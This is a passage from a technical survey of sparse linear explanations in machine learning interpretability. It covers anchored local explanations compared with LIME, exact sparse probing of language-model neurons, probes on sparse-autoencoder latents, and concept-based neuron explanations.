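| Meet one | 6/16 | 0 | −1 | ¼ |
| Meet neither | 1/16 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The fidelity error is 15/64, or 0.23. Only the neighbors in the first row have the same value as the applicant, and a quarter of them lack a long credit history, so the relevance error is 0.25.

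Without anchoring, the formula with the lowest fidelity error is −0.44 + 0.56 × income, a constant plus one condition. Its fidelity error is only 0.18, but it gives the applicant a value of 0.125 instead of 1. The model refuses most neighbors, and the formula fits them better by giving the applicant too low a value. Its relevance error is 0.44, because 7 out of 16 neighbors with enough income fail one of the other conditions.

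Adding 0.875 to the constant would anchor this explanation, but its relevance error would still be 0.44, because both sides of w·z = w·x would rise by the same amount and the same neighbors would count as equivalent. Anchoring helps in this example because it makes the search select a second condition instead of a constant.

### Why relevance error is hard to minimize

Minimizing relevance error exactly combines two hard problems: searching over supports and, for each candidate, averaging the model's outputs over exponentially many neighbors. Koriche and colleagues prove that for neural networks the combined problem is NP^PP-hard. Problems in PP involve deciding whether more than half of a vast number of possibilities meet some condition. NP^PP contains the problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could guess a solution and then get instant answers to PP problems.

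Their proof starts from one of the hardest problems in this class, which is to decide whether the first k variables of a logical formula can be set so that most settings of the remaining variables make the formula true. A network of ReLU neurons can compute any logical formula, so one can build a network in which choosing k features for an explanation corresponds to setting the first k variables. An explanation with a low enough relevance error then exists exactly when such a setting exists.

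To make this work, Koriche and colleagues had to close two loopholes. First, an explanation could select features from the remaining variables, so they replace each of those variables with the XOR of k + 1 new features. Knowing k of these features reveals nothing about their XOR, so selecting them doesn't help. Second, an explanation's weights could cancel, which groups several combinations of feature values together. Its relevance error is then the average over those combinations, so at least one of them has an error no higher than the average. The network is built so that if any combination has a low enough error, one that matches x does too.

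The problem can be hard even for simple models. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) notes that for decision trees, small sets of features that nearly determine a prediction are hard to find, or even to approximate. It gives an efficient method for a relaxed version of the problem when the model is linear. *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider) develops algorithms for decision trees, decision lists and decision sets.

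Estimating the relevance error of one given explanation is much easier. We can sample neighbors, keep those with w·z = w·x, and compare the model's outputs for them with f(x). With k = 5 and σ = 1, at least 21% of the neighbors qualify. Searching for weights with a low error is difficult because a tiny change in the weights can change which neighbors qualify, which makes the estimated error jump. Methods that depend on a smooth or convex loss therefore can't minimize it.

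### From fidelity to relevance

Fidelity error is ordinary squared loss, so Koriche and colleagues minimize that instead. They justify this with a bound that holds for every anchored explanation with at most k nonzero weights:

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

The proof is short. Let A be the set of neighbors with w·z = w·x.

1. Because the explanation is anchored, w·z = f(x) for every neighbor in A. On A, the loss in the relevance error, ¼(f(z) − f(x))², is therefore the same as the loss in the fidelity error, ¼(f(z) − w·z)².
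2. The fidelity error also includes the losses outside A, which can't be negative. It is therefore at least P(A) times the relevance error.
3. A contains every neighbor that matches x on the support. Each feature matches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so P(A) is at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k).

In the loan example, the factor is (4/3)², or 1.78, and the bound for the anchored explanation is 0.42, which is above its actual relevance error of 0.25. The same formula would give 0.33 for the unanchored explanation, which is below its actual relevance error of 0.44, so the bound can fail without anchoring.

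For k = 5 and σ = 1, the factor is (1 + 0.368)⁵ ≈ 4.79. For the same k, it is 32 at σ = 0, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3. Relevance error is at most 1, so with a factor of 4.79 the bound is informative only when the fidelity error is below about 0.21. A formula that gives zero for every input has a fidelity error of 0.25 on any classifier, so an explanation has to fit noticeably better than that for the bound to guarantee anything.

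The bound also works in only one direction. In the loan example, 0.9 × income + 0.1 × debt has the same relevance error as the version with equal weights, but its fidelity error is 0.29 instead of 0.23. Even if a solver proves that no five-feature explanation has a fidelity error below some level, such an explanation could still have a very low relevance error. The method therefore can't certify the smallest number of features needed for a given relevance error.

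### Solving the problem on a sample

In practice, Koriche and colleagues sample m neighbors, query the model on each, and then

minimize (1/m) Σ ¼(w·zᵢ − f(zᵢ))²
subject to w·x = f(x), ‖w‖₀ ≤ k and −1 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1.

This is best-subset selection with one extra equation for anchoring. They solve it with Gurobi, which can certify the result.

Their faster alternative is iterative hard thresholding. It starts with the constant explanation f(x). At each step, it adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, then moves to the nearest anchored explanation with at most k nonzero weights. With enough samples, the resulting explanation's fidelity error is provably at most a constant factor times the optimum, plus a small tolerance. For k = 5 and σ = 1, that factor is about 516, so the guarantee is very weak.

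The certificate compares explanations only on the sampled neighbors. Koriche and colleagues also prove a bound for the whole neighborhood, and the number of samples it requires grows only with the logarithm of d. But for k = 5 and 100 features, it takes about 2.9 million samples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the fidelity error is at most 0.1 higher than on the sample. With the 5,000 samples they used in their main experiment, the bound is too loose to be useful. Measuring the error on new neighbors is more informative, since the model can label as many as the user wants. When they did this, the average fidelity errors for each dataset were within 0.005 of those on the original sample.

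### The 2026 experiment

Koriche and colleagues tested the method on 16 public tabular datasets covering subjects such as credit approval, house prices and bicycle rentals. The datasets had between 12 and 1,652 features after conversion to binary. The classifiers were neural networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and the networks that predicted numbers had three hidden layers. The researchers explained the outputs for ten inputs from each dataset, using k = 5, σ = 1, 5,000 neighbors and a limit of 120 seconds per explanation.

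Gurobi certified all 100 explanations for the ten datasets with up to 69 features. For the six datasets with 149 features or more, it certified only 2 of 60. When it ran out of time, a relaxation still gave a loose lower bound on the fidelity error. On a dataset with 644 features, the best explanations found had an average error of 0.124 and the lower bound was 0.077, a gap of 38%. Specialized solvers have certified far larger regressions, so these limits partly reflect the use of a general-purpose solver and the lack of a ridge penalty.

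Thresholding took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation on a GPU. Its average fidelity error matched Gurobi's to three decimal places on 12 of the 16 datasets and was at most 6% higher on the others. The table shows average errors on new neighbors for six of the datasets. For the last two, most or all of Gurobi's explanations are the best it found within the time limit.

| Dataset | Features | Fidelity error: Gurobi | Fidelity error: LIME | Relevance error: Gurobi | Relevance error: thresholding | Relevance error: LIME |
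|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 20 | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.137 |
| California Housing | 32 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Adult | 42 | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.228 | 0.405 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 1,652 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.047 |

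The bound held but was far from tight. For Credit Approval, it allows an average relevance error of up to 0.51, and the measured value was 0.007. For Nomao, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information. The bound also loosens as the budget grows, but relevance error fell with each additional feature in tests on four datasets with budgets from one to eight.

The COMPAS results show the difference between what the solver certifies and what the user wants. Gurobi proved all ten of its explanations optimal, yet their average relevance error was 0.070, compared with 0.057 for the thresholding method. This difference may be due to chance, because both values vary widely between inputs. Even a real difference would be consistent with the certificates, which cover only fidelity error on the sample.

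### Anchoring mattered more than certification

LIME had a lower fidelity error than Gurobi on most of the datasets, but a higher relevance error on 15 of the 16. They tied on the remaining one, where every method was nearly perfect. LIME's relevance error was typically 1.3 times Gurobi's, and on Credit Approval it was six times Gurobi's.

LIME had a lower fidelity error, but none of its 160 explanations was anchored. When Gurobi has certified an explanation, only one that violates a constraint can have a lower error on the same sample. LIME respected the budget and the weight limit, so its advantage in those cases must come from the lack of anchoring rather than from a better search. Across all tasks, the size of this advantage correlated at 0.92 with the distance between LIME's value for x and the model's output. In seven of the 80 classification tasks, this distance was more than 1, so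 LIME's value was closer to the opposite decision.

On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, both anchored methods had a lower relevance error with 100 neighbors than LIME had with 100,000.

Since thresholding did about as well as exact search, the proof of optimality made little difference to the quality of the explanations. Anchoring seems to have mattered much more, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect because the methods also differ in how they select features. Koriche and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings. According to its documentation, LIME uses greedy forward selection by default for up to six features, and the lasso is only an option. It also fits the weights with ridge regression by default. Running an exact solver with and without anchoring on the same neighbors would separate these effects.

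As in the loan example, anchoring LIME's explanations by changing their constant would not change their relevance error. Their higher relevance error must therefore come from the features LIME selected or from weights that cancel. Correcting an explanation's value for x afterward can't fix this, so the constraint has to be part of the search.

### How realistic the neighbors are

All of these errors are averages over a neighborhood that the user defines. A large σ makes almost any anchored explanation look good. With 20 features and σ = 5, 87% of the sampled neighbors are identical to x, so even an explanation that is just a constant has a relevance error of at most 0.13. The same σ also produces different neighborhoods for different datasets. At σ = 1, about 5 features flip on average in a dataset with 20, and about 444 in a dataset with 1,652.

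Many of the neighbors are also impossible inputs. Koriche and colleagues divide each numerical attribute with more than four values into four ranges and use one binary feature per range. For a real house, exactly one of the four features for income in the area is +1. But the sampling flips each feature independently, so a neighbor may have an income in two ranges at once or in none. At σ = 1, the four features of an attribute remain consistent only about 40% of the time. California Housing has eight such attributes, so only about one neighbor in 1,500 describes a possible house. The certified explanation therefore mostly describes how the network responds to inputs it would never receive in use.

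The encoding also affects the budget, because five features are five ranges or categories, several of which may belong to the same attribute. Koriche and colleagues suggest extending the method to count attributes instead, and to sample neighbors that follow the real data more closely.

More realistic neighbors would probably make the search harder. When features flip independently, they are uncorrelated except by chance, and simple selection methods work well on uncorrelated predictors. This may explain much of the thresholding method's success. Income and debt are correlated in real data, as are many neurons in a layer, so exact search could have a larger advantage on such features.

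## Sparse probes that select neurons

A sparse probe predicts a human label from a few neurons. There are thousands of neurons to choose from, and many are correlated, so exact search could help more here than it did with neighbors whose features flip independently. Gurnee and colleagues tried exact search in 2023 with a method they called optimal sparse probing.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probed seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features in ten categories. The features included the language of a text, the programming language of a source file, a word's part of speech, compound words such as "social security", and facts about people such as their occupation. Each feature became a yes-or-no label, and each layer had its own probes. For labels that apply to a whole text, the paper first averaged each neuron's activation over the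 text. These averages can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French in general from one that responds only to French nouns.

### Poor neurons or a poor classifier

If a probe with five neurons performs badly, the layer may contain no good set of five neurons, the selection method may have missed it, or the classifier may have used the neurons poorly. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that researchers can easily mistake a difference between classifiers for a difference between selection methods.

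Antverg and Belinkov mainly studied multilingual BERT, a language model that represents each word at each layer as 768 numbers. They ranked these coordinates by how informative they seemed about a grammatical attribute, such as tense or gender, and gave the top k to a classifier. One ranking used the size of the weights in a linear classifier trained on all the coordinates. Another came from *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020), which treats choosing coordinates as a combinatorial problem and uses a greedy search. Its classifier models the activations as Gaussian, so fitting it once to all the coordinates also gives the classifier for any subset. Antverg and Belinkov added a simpler ranking, by the difference between the classes' average activations.

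They then tried every ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier. As controls, they used a random order and each ranking in reverse, with the least informative coordinates first. In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, the proper rankings beat the random order, which beat the reversed rankings. In the others, one classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better, partly because it memorized the labels of individual words. At other times the linear classifier did better, because few or none of the informative coordinates had a Gaussian distribution.

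Comparing rankings under the same classifier is fairer. When Antverg and Belinkov did this with small sets of coordinates, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with the ranking from its own weights.

Selecting coordinates by rank also means that the top two always include the top one. In the earlier example, where y = x₁ + x₂ and x₃ is a noisy copy of y, the best single predictor is x₃ but the best pair is {x₁, x₂}, so no ranking can select both.

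If an exact solver proves that no other set of five neurons gives a lower loss, then poor selection can't explain a high loss. The loss might still be high because the probe is linear. For example, no linear probe can compute XOR from its two inputs.

### Optimal sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues used a solver from *Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017) to train a sparse support vector machine. This is a linear classifier that gives each text a score, w·x + b, and predicts "yes" if the score is positive. With labels y of +1 and −1, the solver aims to

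minimize Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + ‖w‖²/(2γ) subject to ‖w‖₀ ≤ k.

The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero when a score has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1. A French text with a score of 0.4 adds 0.6 to the loss, and one with a score of −1 adds 2. The second term is a ridge penalty, which is stronger when γ is smaller. The solver uses cutting planes to find the best support and prove that it is optimal.

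Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys tested the solver on synthetic data with 1,000 predictors, 30 of which determined the label. With few observations, the solver needed thousands of planes and reached the three-minute time limit, but with many it needed far fewer and finished in seconds. It needed about a third as many planes with the hinge loss as with the logistic loss, which is a practical reason to prefer the hinge loss for probes.

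They also used the solver to distinguish two types of lung cancer from the activity of 14,858 genes in 1,145 patients. A probe on a layer of 16,384 neurons would have only slightly more candidates to select from. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. The sparse support vector machine used 30 genes and had an AUC of 0.975, while a version with a lasso penalty used 172 genes and had an AUC of 0.970.

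### What the certificates covered

Gurnee and colleagues gave the exact solver only the 50 neurons in each layer whose average activation differed most between the two classes. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five of these 50, a tiny fraction of the number for a whole layer. There are only 19,600 ways to choose three, few enough to fit a probe for each without a special solver.

A filter of this kind can discard a neuron that is useful only in combination with another. Suppose half of the texts are in French and half, independently, are formal. Neuron a has an activation of 2 for texts that are both French and formal, 1 for texts that are only one of these, and 0 for the rest. Neuron b has an activation of 1 for formal texts and 0 for the rest. Then a − b is 1 for French texts and 0 for all others, so the two neurons together identify French texts perfectly. Neuron a alone classifies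 at most 75% of texts correctly. But b has the same average activation for French and non-French texts, so a ranking by mean difference puts it last.

The solver also had a 60-second time limit, and the average runtime was 53 seconds. It often reached the limit, especially at larger budgets, and then returned the best support it had found without proving it optimal.

When the solver did finish, the proof applied to the hinge loss at one ridge strength. Gurnee and colleagues note that the penalty often has to be fairly strong for the solver to converge quickly. A strong penalty can make exact search return the same neurons as the simple ranking. Suppose it keeps every score between −1 and 1. The hinge loss of each text is then exactly 1 − y(w·x + b). If each class has half of the n texts, these losses add up to n − (n/2)(w·D), where D lists each neuron's difference in average activation between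 the classes. Adding the ridge penalty and choosing the best coefficients for a support S gives a total of

n − (γn²/8) Σ Dⱼ², where the sum runs over the neurons in S.

Under a strong enough penalty, the certified optimum is the k neurons with the largest absolute mean differences, which are the top k in the ranking. With a weaker penalty, texts that the probe already classifies confidently stop contributing to the loss, so the best neurons are those that help classify the remaining texts.

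After selecting the neurons, Gurnee and colleagues fitted a new logistic regression to them and measured its F1 score on texts they had held out. F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of texts the probe labels French that really are French, and recall is the share of French texts that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The certificate applies to the hinge loss, not to the logistic loss or F1. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys point out that their duality argument fails even for the plain error rate, because the error rate isn't convex in the coefficients. A support with a certified hinge loss can therefore have a lower F1 than one found by a heuristic, even on the same data.

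### How exact search compared with ranking

Gurnee and colleagues compared exact search with several heuristics. One fitted a logistic regression with an L1 (lasso) penalty and ranked neurons by their absolute coefficients. Another ranked them by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships between one neuron and the label. For each model and feature, they took the best layer's F1 score, then averaged these scores.

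| Selection method | Candidates per layer | F1, k = 1 | F1, k = 3 | F1, k = 5 | F1, k = 8 | Average runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 1,024 | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 seconds |
| Mean difference | 1,024 | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 seconds |
| Mutual information | 1,024 | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32 seconds |
| L1-based ranking | 1,024 | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 8 seconds |
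| Exact search | 50 | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53 seconds |

With one neuron, exact search compares only 50 candidates, and it did no better than the ranking by mean difference. With three neurons, it scored highest, but only by 0.005. With eight, the L1-based ranking was slightly ahead. That method could select from about 20 times as many neurons, and it evaluated them together rather than one at a time.

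These results favor the fast methods for a researcher who only wants a few neurons that predict a label well. Mean difference took 0.3 seconds and came within 0.012 of exact search at every budget. But the results don't show that it finds nearly the best neurons in a layer, because the exact solver could choose only from neurons that mean difference had already ranked near the top. Both methods would miss a neuron like b in the example above.

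The small average differences might also hide large differences on some tasks. An average gain of 0.012 could mean a gain of 0.12 on a tenth of the tasks and none on the rest. Similar scores don't mean that the methods chose the same neurons, since swapping a neuron for a near-copy can leave the score almost unchanged.

Exact search looks more useful if the goal is a small explanation. It reached an average F1 of 0.891 with five neurons, while the ranking by mean difference needed eight to reach 0.890. Anyone using that ranking to estimate how many neurons this F1 requires would have overestimated by three. The L1-based ranking also reached 0.890 with five, so a better heuristic was enough to find the smaller size, but only a lower bound could prove that four neurons were too few.

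Gurnee and colleagues suggest using fast heuristics to find promising layers and neurons, then exact methods to improve and verify the selection. For the verification to cover the whole layer, the first step would have to use safe screening instead of a cutoff at 50 neurons.

### Smallest in which coordinates

Even a search of the whole layer would find the smallest set only for one choice of coordinates. Suppose a feature exactly equals the activation of one neuron, and the layer's 16,384 neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance. That neuron alone gives an R² of 1. A random rotation of the axes preserves the information in the activations, and a linear model with all the coordinates still fits perfectly. But the feature is now spread over every coordinate, with a typical coefficient of about 1/128, and the best five together account for less than 1% of its variance. An exact solver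 could certify the best five in either case, but the feature would look localized only in the original coordinates.

Rotating the coordinates can change how many of a probe's coefficients are zero, so a claim that a feature needs only three neurons assumes that neurons are more meaningful than other directions. A ridge-penalized probe that uses all the coordinates doesn't need this assumption, because rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared coefficients.

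Gurnee and colleagues tested this assumption on compound words in four early layers of Pythia 1B. They multiplied the activations by a random matrix, which turned each coordinate into a random mixture of all the neurons. For both the original and the mixed activations, they took the 100 coordinates with the largest mean differences, trained a probe on each one, and compared the F1 scores of the best 50. They repeated this with five random matrices. Individual neurons predicted the compound words better than the random mixtures. Probes on several neurons generally had a lower loss than probes on the same number of mixtures.

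For most compound words, between one and five neurons stood out, but the rest of the top 50 also had high scores. The loss fell steadily as the probes used more neurons, then leveled off. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the point where it leveled off may indicate how many neurons the network uses for the feature, which could be more than the smallest number that classifies well.

The test supports counting neurons in these layers, but it doesn't show that a neuron has only one meaning. The task was also easy, because the probes only had to distinguish "social security" from phrases that contain one of the two words. Gurnee and colleagues think this made the random mixtures look better than they would on a harder task.

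### Superposition and the number of neurons

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. At least some neurons must then respond to several unrelated features. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. But these other phrases mostly differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations therefore separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed, a pattern that the best one-neuron probe would miss.

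Their paper includes a construction that places features at equal angles around a circle, so that two coordinates can represent any number of them. If there are five features and no two ever occur together, a linear probe with both coordinates can separate each feature from the other four. One coordinate is enough for the features at 0°, 72° and 288°, but those at 144° and 216° need both. The smallest probe is therefore larger for some features only because of where the axes happen to point. If the features at 72° and 288° did occur together, their sum would point to 0° and could be mistaken for the feature there.

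This helps explain why compound words suit superposition. Only one compound word can end at a given word, so they never interfere in this way. A text's language or topic can occur with many other features, and Gurnee and colleagues found apparently dedicated neurons for such properties, mostly in middle layers. On average, probes needed fewer neurons to reach a given accuracy in larger models, but this varied by feature. A larger model may replace one general neuron with several specialized ones, such as separate neurons for capitals in abbreviations, in constants in computer code and in shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model.

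A probe can need several neurons to detect a feature even without superposition. A probe for athletes might combine separate neurons for football, basketball and baseball players. A researcher can check for this, because only one of the neurons is active for each athlete. But a probe for living female soccer players might combine one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. All three would be active together, as they would be under superposition, so this check can't distinguish the two cases.

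Some labels have no small probe that predicts them well. When Gurnee and colleagues tried to distinguish true from false factual statements, accuracy kept improving until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected whether an ending was unexpected rather than whether it was false. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, trained sparse probes for snakes and for a visual texture pattern in an image classifier. The probes detected both concepts to some extent, but much less accurately than probes with no limit on the number of neurons. Halfway through training, the researchers kept the k largest weights and set the rest to zero. This method does not guarantee the best k neurons, so better selection might have closed part of the gap.

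High scores can also be misleading. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers in a dataset of titles and random other text. But when Gurnee and colleagues counted all the words that activated it, less than half were in titles. The rest were in section headings, which were too rare in the random text to affect the score.

Any linear probe is also limited in what it can detect. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that if a layer represents a million possible concepts, with 100 active at a time, a nonlinear method could recover the active ones from about 920 dimensions, but a linear method would need about 20,000. These estimates are rough because they ignore the constant factors in the underlying theorems. A typical layer output has about 4,000 dimensions, which would be enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear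 one. If so, even a proof that no linear probe can detect a concept would not show that the layer lacks the information.

### Probes on sparse-autoencoder latents

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition by giving each feature its own coordinate. If they succeed, a probe should need fewer latents than neurons. But the two counts aren't comparable, because a probe with one latent can depend on thousands of activations. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes, the autoencoder computes its latents by multiplying the whole activation vector by learned weights, adding a constant and applying a nonlinear function.

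Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on autoencoder latents than on the original activations in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and text written by ChatGPT. Most of their tests used Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, and autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents. They took the activations at the last token of each text, ranked the latents by mean difference, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks, which used the original activations with no limit on how many.

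They tested whether adding the latent probes would help a practitioner who already had the baselines. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUC, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and latent probes together, and compared the two choices on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a latent probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

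The researchers had expected latents to help more in difficult conditions, because a small set of meaningful coordinates should make overfitting less likely. The latents gave no average improvement when there were as few as two training examples or when one class made up only 5% of the data. With up to half of the training labels flipped at random, the latent probes did worse than logistic regression on average. They also often generalized worse to new kinds of text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but when the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

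An earlier study had found a small advantage for latents when a probe could use every token in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that latent probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token, and on 19.6% when the latent probes used each latent's maximum over the text. That share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that could also combine tokens, so part of the apparent advantage had come from using weaker baselines.

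Individual latents did reveal problems in the datasets. One latent separated ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts ended with a period more often. Another had an AUC of about 0.99 for each of three news topics, but only because it tracked article length. With a budget of one latent, an exact solver could correctly select either of these. The researchers also found the punctuation problem using ordinary logistic regression, so finding it didn't require latents.

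These results compare how well the probes predict, so they don't show whether latents give smaller explanations. The baselines could use every coordinate, while the latent probes could use only a limited number of latents, and the latent probes' AUC generally rose as that number increased. Kantamneni and colleagues also chose the latents by ranking them, so a better search might have found better sets of 16.

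*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that when core parts of an autoencoder kept their random starting values, its best single latents predicted labels about as accurately as those of a fully trained autoencoder. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a label by chance, so a small k may reflect the size of the dictionary rather than what the autoencoder learned. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared probe coefficients with the measured effects of latents. Even where the two agreed in sign, the probe overstated the effect by a median factor of about 7.5 to 11.

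Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the poor results come from how autoencoders learn their dictionaries rather than from the idea of sparse coordinates. In their synthetic tests, a method that solves a new sparse regression for each input recovered the concepts almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but still failed with an autoencoder's dictionary. On a standard set of probing tasks, solving for each input with a separately learned dictionary beat one common type of autoencoder on all eight datasets for Gemma 2 2B. For Pythia 70M, it was the only unsupervised method they tested that beat probes on the original activations.

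### Exact probes since 2023

No later study appears to have used an exact solver to select neurons or latents. Researchers still mostly rank them by mean difference. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) uses this ranking to detect unnatural prompts from a model's activations. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses it to select one, two or five latents for 35 classification tasks. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) divides each coordinate by its average size when active, so that coordinates with large values don't automatically rank high, but it still scores them one at a time.

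The solvers have improved. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2025 method for sparse support vector machines with a strict budget, whose relaxations are tighter than those of classical formulations with a coefficient limit M. The GPU solver of Liu, Lodi and Shafiee has certified a logistic model whose features were chosen from far more candidates than a layer of Pythia 6.9B has neurons. A solver like this could search a whole layer using the same logistic loss as the final probe. If it finished on real activations, the certificate would no longer depend on a shortlist of 50 neurons or a change of loss.

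## Sparse linear explanations of activations themselves

A sparse probe predicts a human label from activations. Researchers also fit sparse linear models with activations as the target, in two ways. Concept regression predicts one neuron's activation across many inputs from a few human concepts. Sparse coding writes one input's whole activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. Both are best-subset selection problems, and researchers nearly always solve them with heuristics.

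### Predicting a neuron from concepts

Oikarinen and Weng describe their 2024 method as the inverse of a linear probe. Most earlier methods described a neuron by the images that activate it most. To see how much this misses, Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of an image classifier, ResNet-50, to zero and measured how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect. They therefore tried to predict the activation on all images, in four steps:

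1. Build a concept matrix. Each entry is the probability that a given concept appears in a given image. Human labels supply these values where they exist. Otherwise SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, estimates them.
2. Fit a linear model to all the concepts at once, with a penalty that is almost entirely a lasso penalty. This removes many concepts, but Oikarinen and Weng found it hard to get a stable model with only about five.
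3. Shorten the list with a greedy search. At each step, try the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and add the one that helps most. Stop at ten concepts, or when no addition raises the correlation on validation images by at least 0.02. Fit the final coefficients by least squares.
4. Test the formula on new images. A different SigLIP model scores the selected concepts, the formula converts these scores into predicted activations, and the result is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

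For neurons near the end of ResNet-50, the formulas averaged 4.7 concepts and a correlation of 0.38, about twice the correlation of the best earlier method. Average correlations for four other networks ranged from 0.22 to 0.50. A few neurons in a vision transformer had correlations above 0.9. But a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to an R² of about 0.14, so a typical formula leaves most of the neuron's variation unexplained.

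Oikarinen and Weng suggest three possible causes: the neurons have no simple explanation, the method finds poor explanations, or the model that scores the new images makes mistakes. An exact solver could rule out one version of the second cause by proving that no other five concepts on the list fit the training images better. Their own comparisons suggest that this would not raise the scores much:

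| Version of the method (ResNet-50) | Average correlation on new images |
|---|---|
| SigLIP scores for 8,438 concepts, greedy search | 0.377 |
| Same, but keeping the five largest weights instead of searching | 0.377 |
| 20,000 common English words as the concept list | 0.356 |
| The 1,000 ImageNet class names as the concept list | 0.338 |
| Scores from CLIP, an older image–text model | 0.324 |
| Human labels, with classes and broader categories as the concept list | 0.292 |

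Changing the concepts or their scores made a clear difference, but replacing the greedy search made almost none. However, the greedy search and its replacement are both heuristics that start from the same lasso weights, so both could miss a much better set of concepts.

### What a certificate would leave open

Errors in the concept scores can make the wrong concept optimal. Suppose a neuron responds only to skis. If the ski scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the actual presence of skis, the scores explain 49% of the neuron's variance. If snow has a correlation of 0.8 with skis and the snow scores are perfectly accurate, snow explains 64%. An exact solver would certify snow as the best single concept, and more images would not change the result.

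Errors shared by the scoring and testing models can also raise results in the test on new images. SigLIP scores beat human labels by 0.085 when another SigLIP model did the testing, but by only 0.042 when a CLIP model did. Oikarinen and Weng note that the testing model had trouble with some labels, such as "leporid", a category that includes rabbits.

Another assumption is that the concept list contains the right concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs it describes and a neuron as the set of inputs that activate it. The two kinds of set need not match. A neuron that seems to respond to several unrelated things may respond to one coherent set that has no human name, and no search over human concepts could then find it. The paper also shows why a probe and a concept regression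 can give different answers. A neuron that is active for every tiger and every car belongs on a list of neurons that detect tigers, but "tiger" alone doesn't explain it.

Finally, the concepts might not combine by addition, and a certificate would not reveal this. Fitting all the concepts at once would show how much of the error comes from the concept list and how much from the limit on how many concepts can be used. This comparison has to use held-out images, because 8,438 unrelated predictors would explain about 24% of the variance in 35,000 training images by chance.

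### Certified logical explanations

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) finds and certifies a different kind of neuron explanation, logical formulas such as "(cat OR car) AND white". The method first reduces the neuron to on or off at each location in an image, usually counting only its highest activations as on. A formula's score is the number of locations where the neuron is on and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

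The search avoids evaluating every formula by bounding the scores, much as branch-and-bound does for linear models. Suppose a neuron is on at 50 locations that each have several labels, and 40 of them are labeled "cat" and 30 "white". Then "cat OR white" must cover between 40 and 50 of them, and "cat AND white" between 20 and 30. Similar bounds apply to the locations where the neuron is off. Together, these bounds give an upper limit on the score of a formula and of any longer formula built from it. If that limit is below the best score found so far, the search can discard all of these formulas.

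The usual heuristic for finding a logical formula that explains a neuron is beam search. La Rosa and Gilpin found that 10–40% of its explanations were not optimal when concepts overlapped, and that their exact search took a similar amount of time. This is some evidence that exact search could also improve linear explanations, where overlapping concepts are correlated predictors. The results don't carry over directly, because a linear model predicts how active the neuron is, while a logical formula predicts only whether it is on.

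### A local guarantee for one neuron

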